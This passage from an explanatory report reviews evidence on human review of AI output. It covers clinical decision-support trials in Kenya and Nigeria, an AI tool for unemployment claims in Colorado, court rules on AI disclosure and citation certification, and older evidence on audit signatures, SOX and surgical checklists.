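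Each time a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o. A green tick means the model flagged no problems, and a yellow bell marks advice the clinician can choose to read. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covers 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

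At first, the warnings changed little. The tool also ran silently for clinicians in the control group, so Penda could see which warnings they would have received. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning. Penda's staff read the warnings and thought most were good, so they looked into why clinicians did not act on them.

Some of the reasons were technical. The software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and warnings sometimes arrived after the clinician had moved on. Others had to do with how people worked. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, and it was awkward to take back advice they had just given.

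Penda cut the tool's average response time to under three seconds and stopped it from issuing red warnings about minor gaps in a patient's history. Penda also coached clinicians to write notes during the visit and chose respected colleagues at each clinic to show others how they used the tool. Managers told each clinician how often their visits ended with an unresolved red warning and how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended this way fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

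| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. After the changes, all four reductions were statistically significant.

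This is unusually direct field evidence that a log can help improve work. Requiring clinicians to acknowledge each warning had not been enough, but Penda's records showed which clinicians were leaving warnings unresolved, and managers used that information within weeks. However, Penda introduced technical fixes, coaching and personal feedback at around the same time, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

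A death in the first month shows why a log needs to record whether clinicians saw the warnings. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had issued several red warnings that recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. Nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them, because the software did not yet record acknowledgements and did not display red warnings reliably.

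The tool also made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Korom and colleagues estimate that using the tool in about 14 visits prevents a treatment error in one of them, which works out at roughly 50 minutes of extra clinician time. That seems worthwhile if the error is a dangerous prescription, and less so if it is a missing follow-up instruction. The tool also prevented other kinds of errors in that same time.

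OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. The physicians on the panel often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. More fundamentally, they judged only the written record. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be better documentation of the same care. Eight days later, similar shares of patients in the two groups said they did not feel better (3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it).

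### Better notes and better care

A study in Nigeria shows that better notes and better care can differ greatly. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano. Each worker examined a patient, wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and compared the two plans without being told which was the revised one.

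The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients and said the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. The physicians saw hardly any improvement. In the cases where the original and revised plans appeared in random order, they found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the AI's comments reduced that share by less than one percentage point.

Senior doctors also reviewed the records of 59 patients whom they had not met. The share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had examined these patients found a drop of only four points, which could be due to chance. The senior doctors may have been better judges, particularly of the long-term risks of high blood pressure, which accounted for much of the disagreement. But the examining physicians knew things about the patients that the records left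 out. Penda's raters also had only the notes, so their ratings may have the same weakness.

The Nigerian health workers were also poor at separating good advice from bad. They made the final decision, and they knew that the advice might be wrong and that they should adopt only what they agreed with. Abaluck and colleagues used another AI model to classify each recommendation by whether it would bring the plan closer to the physician's. Their published counts imply that workers followed about 37% of the recommendations that would have brought it closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away.

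Workers also reported an AI error in only 0.5% of cases, although ten of the 18 who answered a question about errors at the end of the study said that the AI had made some. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that this may be because anyone who reported an error had to write an explanation. If so, an organisation that relied on such a log would have concluded that its AI rarely made errors.

A larger trial at Penda then measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. An expert panel decided which cases counted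 as treatment failure.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from no effect. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures but could easily have missed a modest benefit.

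The notes improved again, with experts more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. This time, the researchers added no incentives or enforcement to make clinicians act on the warnings. Of 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings, the panel judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28% of cases.

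The clinicians had good advice and were free to use it, but patients' outcomes did not measurably improve. Poor uptake may be one reason. Another is that most patients at a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real reduction in errors would prevent few treatment failures.

### A tool that beat the past but not its control group

In Colorado, a Stanford-led team tested AI on part of the work of handling unemployment claims. When someone quits a job and claims unemployment benefit, an official called an adjudicator has to find out why they left. The worker may say they quit over unsafe conditions, while the employer says they stopped coming. The adjudicator often has to send both sides follow-up questions, and poor questions can delay the claim or lead to a wrong decision.

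Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a tool that suggests topics and drafts these questions. Because claims data could not leave the state's computers, they used a small open model, which they trained on questions written by experienced adjudicators. Eight adjudicators worked through old claims, alternating between weeks with and without the tool. They produced 788 sets of questions, and six members of the agency's quality team compared sets for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

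The claims were real but already closed, so nobody received the questions and no claimant was waiting. The trial therefore falls between a laboratory experiment and a test in daily work.

| Comparison | Quality team's preference |
|---|---|
| AI draft alone or the questions originally sent | AI draft 54%, original 31% |
| Adjudicator without AI or the questions originally sent | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% |
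| Adjudicator with AI or adjudicator without AI | No reliable difference |
| Adjudicator with AI or AI draft alone | Adjudicator with AI reliably preferred |

The tool improved neither average quality nor speed compared with the same adjudicators working without AI. It saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance. All eight adjudicators found it useful, and reviewers preferred its drafts to the questions the agency had actually sent, so the tool would have looked like a success if the team had compared it only with past work. But the adjudicators also improved on the old questions without AI, by at least as much.

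Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why the unassisted adjudicators did so well. The agency may have chosen better-than-average adjudicators. The adjudicators had no backlog and could see all the relevant information in one place. They also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful. None of these explanations involves AI, but in a before-and-after comparison their effects would have looked like effects of the tool.

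The same mistake is easy to make with a sign-off rule. Suppose one office of a law firm starts requiring partners to sign off AI-assisted briefs in January, and the share of briefs with a wrong citation falls from 8% to 5% over the year. The office also switches to a better AI model in March, and everyone there knows that the firm has started counting errors. If a second office has the same new model and error counting but no sign-off rule, and its share falls from 8% to 5.5%, the rule probably accounts for only half a percentage point of the first office's three-point improvement.

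*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Denmark's screening programme found 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screenings before it introduced AI and 8.2 afterwards, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. This before-and-after comparison alone could not rule out the effects of other changes in staff, equipment or the women who attended, but the rise in detection is easier to believe because the randomised Swedish trial also found one.

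In the Colorado trial, review improved the AI's draft questions. Adjudicators sent a draft unchanged only 22% of the time and almost never discarded one completely. But the edited questions were only as good as those the adjudicators wrote alone, and took about as long to produce.

The average may hide a benefit for some staff. Two adjudicators said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Without it, their questions were worse than their colleagues', and the quality team strongly preferred the work they did with it. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but an agency that has to hire many beginners during a recession would have good reason to test this.

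### Lending, accounting and software

In an older finance experiment, *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) tested whether people should be able to overrule a model at all. They studied companies that used a machine-generated credit model to decide how much credit to give their business customers. They gave a randomly chosen group of lenders a slider for adjusting the model's assessment, and found that this discretion improved on the model.

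That model was much simpler than current AI systems, so the size of the benefit is a poor guide to today's tools. But the reason for the benefit may still apply, because a lender who has dealt with a customer for years can know things that aren't in the model's data. Radiologists in an earlier experiment likewise did better when they had patient information that the AI lacked. The lending experiment also let lenders choose when to change the result, so they could limit their changes to cases where they knew something relevant. A sign-off rule instead requires people to spend time checking every case.

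Accountants seem to use this kind of discretion when AI handles routine bookkeeping. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) combined a survey of 277 accountants with records from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI-based accounting software. Firms closed their monthly books about 7.5 days sooner with the AI and kept more detailed ledgers. Experienced accountants tended to step in when the software reported low confidence in a transaction's classification, while less experienced accountants were more likely to accept the classification.

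Staff carried out this selective review themselves, and it depended on their knowing when to doubt the software. A firm could make it less dependent on experience by sending every low-confidence transaction to a senior accountant, as the Swedish programme sent high-risk mammograms to a second radiologist. The firm would first have to check that low-confidence transactions contain more errors. Choi and Xie's evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's, because firms and accountants that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in other ways.

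No software team appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned different review rules to AI-written code. This is surprising, because software is one of the easiest fields in which to run one. A version-control system could randomly divide low-risk changes into those that need a named engineer's approval and those that the author can release after automated tests. The team could then trace later faults to the changes that caused them. Since everything else would be the same, the difference in faults between the two groups would measure the effect of approval.

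If 2% of unapproved code changes caused a fault and approval reduced that to 1.5%, such a trial would need about 11,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few teams produced that many low-risk changes when people wrote all the code, but a large company whose AI agents write most of its code could probably do so quickly.

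## What happened when signatures and declarations became compulsory

Courts and regulators have made signatures, declarations and checklists compulsory in several professions, which has created natural experiments. Of the rules discussed below, only the court rules concern AI. The rules for auditors, company accounts and operating theatres are older, but researchers have measured their effects much more thoroughly.

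### A declaration that almost nobody made

Since December 2023, Canada's Federal Court has required anyone who files a document containing AI-generated content to declare it in the first paragraph. The court separately expects them to verify that content. In its updated notice, the Federal Court (2024) says the declaration is only meant to notify the court and the other parties. The idea is that a warned opponent will check citations they would otherwise have trusted.

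The court had received two declarations by November 2024, according to Schmitz (2024), *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*. Chief Justice Paul Crampton later counted "only three or four" among almost 28,000 filings that year (CBA National, *'If you're going to be using AI, we want to know'*), or at most about one in 7,000. If even 1% of the filings contained passages written by AI, about 280 should have had a declaration.

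Crampton suggested that people either were not using AI, did not know about the rule, or were deliberately ignoring it. Lack of use is unlikely to be the main explanation. Crampton said that when speakers at legal conferences asked who used AI, more than half the room raised their hands, although some of those lawyers may have used it only for work that never reached a court.

Some people probably declared nothing because they didn't know about the rule, especially those without a lawyer. The rule's scope is also easy to misunderstand. Smart & Biggar's *Updated Federal Court Notice On The Use Of AI-Generated Content* (2024) explains that the court's test is whether AI acted like a co-author. A lawyer need not declare asking a chatbot to criticise a draft, but must declare asking it for the leading cases, even after checking that every case is real. Many people could reasonably think they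 had nothing to declare once they had verified the answer.

People may also fear that a declaration will make their work look suspect. The court promised in May 2024 that judges would not hold a declaration against anyone, but it can't promise that opponents will ignore one, because the rule is meant to let opponents scrutinize the work more closely.

Enforcement does little to offset lawyers' fear of declaring AI use, because courts usually discover undeclared use only when a filing contains a fake citation. A lawyer who checks the AI's work carefully therefore risks very little by not declaring it, and declaring it would invite extra scrutiny.

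The court first posted videos in which two judges explained what people had to declare, then turned to penalties. Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators* describes practice guidelines from June 2025 that warned of costs orders against people who did not comply. That month the court made its first such order against a lawyer personally, for $100. Schmitz's (2025) *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers* reports that Crampton threatened larger sums and contempt proceedings in October. Crampton also said that very few lawyers had made declarations, but gave no new figure, and the court does not seem to have published one since.

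These numbers are strong evidence that people did not comply, but there were too few declarations to tell whether they improve filings. A declaration might still help the person who receives it. In the mammography experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, radiologists corrected more wrong first readings when they knew the readings came from AI.

Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*, found that 167 of them had no AI policy and only 19 required people to disclose AI use. He recommends that courts promise not to hold disclosure against anyone, but the Federal Court made that promise and still received almost no declarations. His suggestion that courts show people how to check a citation seems more useful. Canada's Social Security Tribunal, for example, tells people to look for each case in a legal database and warns that a case they can't find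 may not exist.

### Certifying that the citations are real

US judges began writing their own rules on AI in 2023, after two New York lawyers filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) reproduces the first orders. Some require filers to say whether they used AI, and others also require them to vouch for the result.

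| Court or judge | What the filer must do |
|---|---|
| Federal Court of Canada | Declare AI-generated content |
| Judge Starr, Texas (2023 order) | Certify at the start of the case that no filing will contain AI-drafted text, or that a person will check any such text |
| Judge Baylson, Pennsylvania (2023 order) | Disclose any use of AI and certify that every citation is accurate |
| Federal district courts in Nebraska and Hawaii | Disclose AI use and certify that someone has verified the output |
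| Ontario civil courts | Certify that the authorities in every written argument are authentic, whether or not AI helped |

The timing of Judge Starr's certificate weakens it as a check. Lawyers file it when they first appear in the case, so they are promising to check briefs that they may not write for another year. They file Judge Baylson's certificate with the document it covers, when there are citations to look up.

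Grossman and colleagues argue that such orders are largely unnecessary. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing already certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their claims. A lawyer who cites an invented case without looking it up breaks that rule whether or not AI was involved. The orders also differ from judge to judge, may force lawyers to reveal how they prepared a case, and may discourage people who can't afford a lawyer from using a tool that would help them.

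The objection that AI disclosure orders are too broad has become stronger since 2023. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) notes that the main legal research services have used AI to rank search results for decades, so a lawyer told to disclose "any" use of AI may not know that they have used it. Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois, one of the first judges to issue an order, withdrew it almost a year later, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. The Illinois Supreme Court advises judges not to require disclosure, although some still do. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule and decided against it.

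The experiments on responsibility support part of this argument. Physicians who read that they were fully responsible for a diagnosis did about as well as those who read nothing. A lawyer who already knows Rule 11 may likewise gain little from signing another promise. But people who represent themselves may not know that chatbots invent cases, so a certificate that explains the problem and what to check could give them new information.

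Compulsory certification could also impose a duty that people who represent themselves are unable to meet. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that New York's model rule on reviewing and certifying AI-assisted filings binds them as well as lawyers wherever a judge adopts it. A certificate will not help someone who doesn't know where court decisions are published. Free resources reduce this problem. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tools from the non-profit Free Law Project that let anyone check citations against court records.

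Some newer rules apply whether or not the filer used AI. Ontario's certificate covers every written argument. Florida has changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Texas has proposed that signers vouch for their citations, quotations and accounts of what courts decided, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). General rules have advantages over AI declarations because filers do not have to work out whether their software counts as AI, and signing does not single anyone out for suspicion.

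National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) proposes that filers attach a copy of every case they cite, and that the court's filing system reject any document with a citation that has no matching case. Courts would then have evidence that each case exists, rather than only a promise to check. This would not stop someone from citing a real case for something it never decided, and courts would have to check that the attached decisions were not invented.

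### What a count of fake citations can show

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known record of AI-fabricated material in court filings. It more than tripled in eleven months, from 712 cases at the end of December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 in late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

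The database covers decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in October, including 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

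The rising count does not show that disclosure rules are failing, although the National Law Review article treats it as evidence that they are. A case enters the database only if somebody used AI, invented material stayed in the filing, the court noticed and wrote about it, and Charlotin found the decision. Certification is meant to affect only whether invented material stays in the filing, and the other conditions have changed a great deal.

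AI use has risen sharply. *From Process to Evidence* cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged about 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. These figures are rough because such software makes mistakes. AI-assisted filings may also contain more citations, and so more chances for error. *The New Pro Se* (2026) looked at complaints that self-represented people wrote without a standard form. It found a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words in those flagged as AI-written after ChatGPT's release, compared with 4.0 in complaints from before the release. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, and Charlotin started collecting them only in April 2025.

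The total can be misleading. Suppose a court receives 100,000 filings a year and introduces a certification rule that halves the share of AI-assisted filings that contain a fake citation.

| | Before the rule | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Share with a fake citation | 5% | 2.5% |
| Filings with a fake citation | 100 | 450 |
| Share that reach the database | 10% | 30% |
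| Entries in the database | 10 | 135 |

The rule worked as intended, yet the number of entries rose more than thirteenfold. Without the rule there would have been 270.

The same caution applies to the apparent improvement in 2026. Charlotin's count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and had reached 117 in the fourth by 23 November. The fall may shrink as he finds more decisions. Judging by the quarterly figures, about 940 of the cases now in the database date from before 2026, roughly 230 more than it contained at the end of December 2025. The count may also have fallen because judges have stopped writing about an error that no longer surprises them.

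Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, but progress on citations has been uneven. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The share of invented or mismatched citations was around 25% for early models, 1.2% for the best model of mid-2024 and 6.6% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 is now about a year old, so newer models could still explain the fall in 2026.

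The remaining errors may also be harder to count. The Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A clerk can find out within minutes that a case does not exist, but has to read a real case to see that it does not support the argument, so fewer of these errors will reach any database.

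### A comparison between judges

No study seems to have compared the accuracy of filings in courts with and without a declaration or certification rule. The US is a good place for such a study, because many judges wrote their own orders and federal district courts usually assign cases to judges largely at random. Researchers could compare briefs in similar cases before two judges in the same courthouse, only one of whom requires a certificate.

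They would have to draw a random sample of all briefs and check the citations themselves. Counting only the errors that judges noticed would be misleading, because a judge who cares enough to write an order probably also looks harder for fakes. Software could now do much of the first pass. GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the planted citation errors when Liu and colleagues tested it on excerpts from legal briefs and short case summaries. But its overall score implies that more than half of its warnings were false alarms, so a person would have to confirm each warning.

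The researchers would also need to record results separately for lawyers and self-represented people, and to include briefs from before each order. If 1% of briefs contained a fake citation and a certificate cut that to 0.5%, they would need about 4,700 briefs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the study might underestimate the effect, since a lawyer who starts checking citations for one judge may do it for every judge.

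### When audit partners had to sign

Auditing provides a cleaner test of the effect of a personal signature, though it doesn't involve AI. A team led by one partner carries out a large audit, but UK audit reports used to carry only the firm's signature. For financial years starting from April 2008, the law required the partner in charge to sign in their own name on the firm's behalf. Nearly everyone complied, so researchers could study the effect of the signature itself.

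Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, examined UK companies before and after the requirement took effect. Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so they used several indirect measures.

- **Abnormal accruals** fell. These are accounting adjustments larger than a company's business would lead one to expect, and they can be a sign that managers are massaging profits.
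- Fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target, another possible sign of massaged figures.
- Auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they record a reservation about the accounts.
- Reported earnings told investors more about a company's value.

Audit fees rose as well. Partners may have done more work before signing, which would explain the better results, or they may have charged more for taking a personal risk. Both the fees and the quality measures are harder to interpret because the rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful.

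Studies elsewhere were less encouraging. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) found no clear improvement after the Netherlands introduced a similar signature. The US audit regulator chose to make firms name the partner on a separate public form rather than require a signature on the report. The rule applied to audit reports issued from the end of January 2017. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared companies affected by the rule with several control groups and found no consistent evidence that it changed audit quality or fees.

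The US rule was weaker than the UK one because partners were named on a form rather than having to sign the accounts. American partners also already had several reasons to be careful, because inspectors reviewed their audits and both their firms and their clients' audit committees knew who had led each one. Investors were the main new audience for the names, and Doxey, Lawson and colleagues (2021) found little sign that investors reacted to them. The rule therefore probably gave partners little new reason to change their behaviour.

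These differences could explain why requiring a signature helped in the UK but requiring a name did not help in the US. But the UK estimate may be too high, because the UK study had weaker control groups than the US study and spanned a financial crisis. Overall, the evidence supports a modest benefit at most, and only where signing adds to the responsibility people already feel.

Unlike many reviewers of AI output, an audit partner who feels uneasy about signing can assign more staff, demand more documents from the client and delay the report. The UK results might not apply to a radiologist who has the same personal responsibility but only ninety seconds per report and no way to get more time.

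### Paying an outsider to test the controls

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under a more demanding requirement in the act, managers must assess their company's internal controls over financial reporting, such as having one employee enter a payment and another approve it. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also test those controls and attest to whether they work. The studies of this requirement did not involve AI.

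Small companies did not have to comply with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) at first, so Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, could compare companies just above and just below the size threshold. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but compliance cost enough to reduce the market value of small companies overall.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) reached a more favourable conclusion by studying small companies that remained exempt from the outside test. They estimated that these companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014 but lost $719 million in earnings because they left weak controls unrepaired. Investors were also late to learn of problems that would have reduced the companies' market value by $935 million. The $935 million represents losses that were recognised late, so it should not be added to the lost earnings.

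The two results conflict less than they appear to. Iliev studied the first years, when companies had to document everything from scratch and before regulators made the auditors' work simpler and cheaper in 2007. The later estimate also depends on a statistical model of which exempt companies had unreported weaknesses, so it is less precise than it looks.

The auditor tests the control itself, which could also be done for AI-assisted work. A hospital's log may show that radiologists approved all 40,000 AI-drafted reports last year. An outside tester would reread the scans for a sample of those reports and count the errors the radiologists had missed. This costs more than collecting signatures, and the experience of small US companies suggests that a small clinic might find it too expensive. Regulators could require the full test only for large organisations and dangerous uses.

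### Checklists that worked in eight hospitals and not in Ontario

Surgery has the best-known example of a safety measure that looked excellent in hospitals that volunteered but disappointing once it became a general requirement. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle to a district hospital in Tanzania. Surgical teams stopped before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating theatre to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient had received antibiotics.

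From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted the checklist. The study did not involve AI.

| | Eight volunteer hospitals | 101 hospitals in Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations studied | About 7,700 | About 216,000 |
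| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Ontario's small improvements could easily be due to chance. The margin of error for deaths runs from a reduction of about a fifth to a slight increase. A worthwhile benefit is therefore still possible, but not one as large as in the eight hospitals, where deaths fell by almost half.

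Supporters of the checklist argue that many Ontario teams never really used it, although the hospitals themselves reported almost perfect compliance. Lucian Leape, a patient safety specialist, made this argument in an editorial published with the Ontario study. He added that teams need training, local leadership and more than three months to change how they work.

At another hospital, Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations on children for which the records showed that staff had completed the part of the checklist due before the first cut. On average, the teams carried out 4 of the 13 items in that part, and no team carried out all of them.

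Sceptics reply that the first study probably exaggerated the benefit. It had no control group. Its hospitals had volunteered, received help and knew researchers were watching, any of which could have improved care without the checklist. Ontario's hospitals also had fewer deaths to prevent. Even in the first study, the fall in deaths at the four hospitals in richer countries could have been due to chance, although complications there clearly fell.

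Later research suggests that both sides are partly right. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Such a drop would be unlikely if the checklist had no effect. In South Carolina, deaths after surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% at 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of training and support, while they rose slightly at the others. This is weaker evidence, because hospitals that complete the programme may be better run in other ways. Together, the two studies make it likely that a checklist helps teams that use it properly, and that ordering hospitals to adopt one often doesn't get teams to use it properly.

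### How closely these cases resemble AI review

Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect compliance with their rule, while people filing at Canada's Federal Court almost completely ignored theirs. Neither compliance rate measures whether the work improved. A law firm that certifies every brief could still be skipping checks, like the surgical team whose record was marked complete after only 4 of 13. Skipping checks is even easier with an AI sign-off form because nobody else is present when it is filled in.

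Surgical checklists suggest that a short list of compulsory checks would suit the parts of AI review where the answer is clear, the check is quick and a mistake is serious. Confirming that a cited case exists meets these conditions, as does confirming which knee to operate on. If the list also asked whether the legal argument is sound, lawyers could easily tick the box without much thought. The list also needs to change with the tool. If newer models seldom invent cases but still misquote them, lawyers should spend their time comparing quotations with the originals.

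The biggest difference from the older examples is how quickly AI systems change. The dangers of an operation were much the same in the three months before and after a hospital adopted its checklist. An AI system's error rate can change several times in the year after a rule takes effect, and its users may switch to another system, so before-and-after studies of AI sign-off rules are especially unreliable. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by introducing the rule first in randomly chosen offices, then checking samples of work from offices with and without the rule over the same months.

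## What work records and surveys show about review time and depth

Much of the software professionals use already records how they review AI output. A hospital's system stores when a doctor opened a patient's message, began a reply and sent it, and a code repository stores who approved each change. These records cover far more work than any experiment, and they come from people working with real patients and deadlines. But people usually choose which work to review carefully, so a link between careful review and good or bad results may have little to do with the review.

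### Time spent on AI-drafted replies

Several health systems have published records of how clinicians handle AI-drafted replies to patients. In a study of the same task by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed two-thirds of the planted errors. The clinician sees the patient's message and a draft, and can start from the draft or a blank reply. The AI cannot send replies itself, so a clinician approves every one.

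In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) randomly chose which of 52 primary care physicians at UC San Diego got AI-generated draft replies first, and followed 70 colleagues who did not get them. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, analysed 919 replies from a Dutch university hospital. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, compared clinicians' times before and during a pilot at Stanford. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 healthcare workers in New York.

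| Health system | Drafts that clinicians used | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego | Not reported | Reading took 22% longer, writing about the same |
| Stanford | 20% | No change in reading or writing |
| Dutch university hospital | 58%, but they kept at least a tenth of the text in fewer than half of these | 153 seconds in total with a draft they kept, 157 from a blank reply |
| New York | 19% | 331 seconds with a draft, 355 without |

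The San Diego figures are the best evidence of the drafts' own effect, because the physicians did not choose who got them first. Physicians with drafts spent longer reading and did not clearly make up that time when writing. Their replies were also 18% longer, which may have helped patients or just given them more to read.

The Dutch records give some idea of how closely clinicians reviewed the drafts. Clinicians who kept at least a tenth of the draft spent a median of 53 seconds reading before they began to write, compared with 34 seconds for those who started from a blank reply. A typical draft had about 50 words, which most people can read in 12 or 13 seconds. The 19 extra seconds were enough to read the draft once, but left little time to compare it with the patient's record. Some clinicians may also have checked facts while editing, which the log counts as writing.

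Drafts may still save time on short replies. The 53 shortest replies based on a draft took a median of 117 seconds in total, 40 seconds less than replies from scratch, although the median length was almost the same. But clinicians probably used drafts that already said what they wanted to say, and wrote their own replies to harder questions.

Clinicians also spend time on drafts they don't use. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* explains that reviewing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out the time saved in New York. Using a draft saved about 24 seconds, so a clinician who uses one draft in five saves nothing if they spend six seconds on each of the other four. The New York system also wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply.

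The time saving was clearer in a small test of AI-written notes about new orthopaedic patients. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* reports that physicians took an average of 55 seconds to edit an AI-written note, compared with 81 seconds to write one from scratch. Such notes, like dictated ones, may be easier to check than drafted advice.

These time figures don't show whether clinicians caught the errors in the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if left uncorrected. The simulation used GPT-4, which is now old, so current drafts may be safer. At that rate, though, a clinician who saw 20 drafts a day would see more than one dangerous draft a day on average.

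### Feeling faster

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians felt the drafts had lightened their work.

In the Stanford pilot, participants' scores for workload and exhaustion fell, but the logs showed no change in how long the same people spent reading or writing. In another pilot that Hu and colleagues describe, staff used only 12% of the drafts, but more than 90% of the nurses believed the tool improved efficiency, empathy and tone.

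The clinicians may still have been right about the benefit. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that starting from a draft may take less mental effort even when it takes just as long, and a less tired doctor may make better decisions later in the day. But asking people whether a tool saves time is a poor way to measure whether it does. If a manager asks staff how long a sign-off rule takes, their answers may similarly reflect how tiresome they find it. The logs would give a better estimate, provided they also cover the time people spend looking things up outside the reply window.

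### Why edits are a poor count of errors

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own would take. The researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations but did not time anyone.

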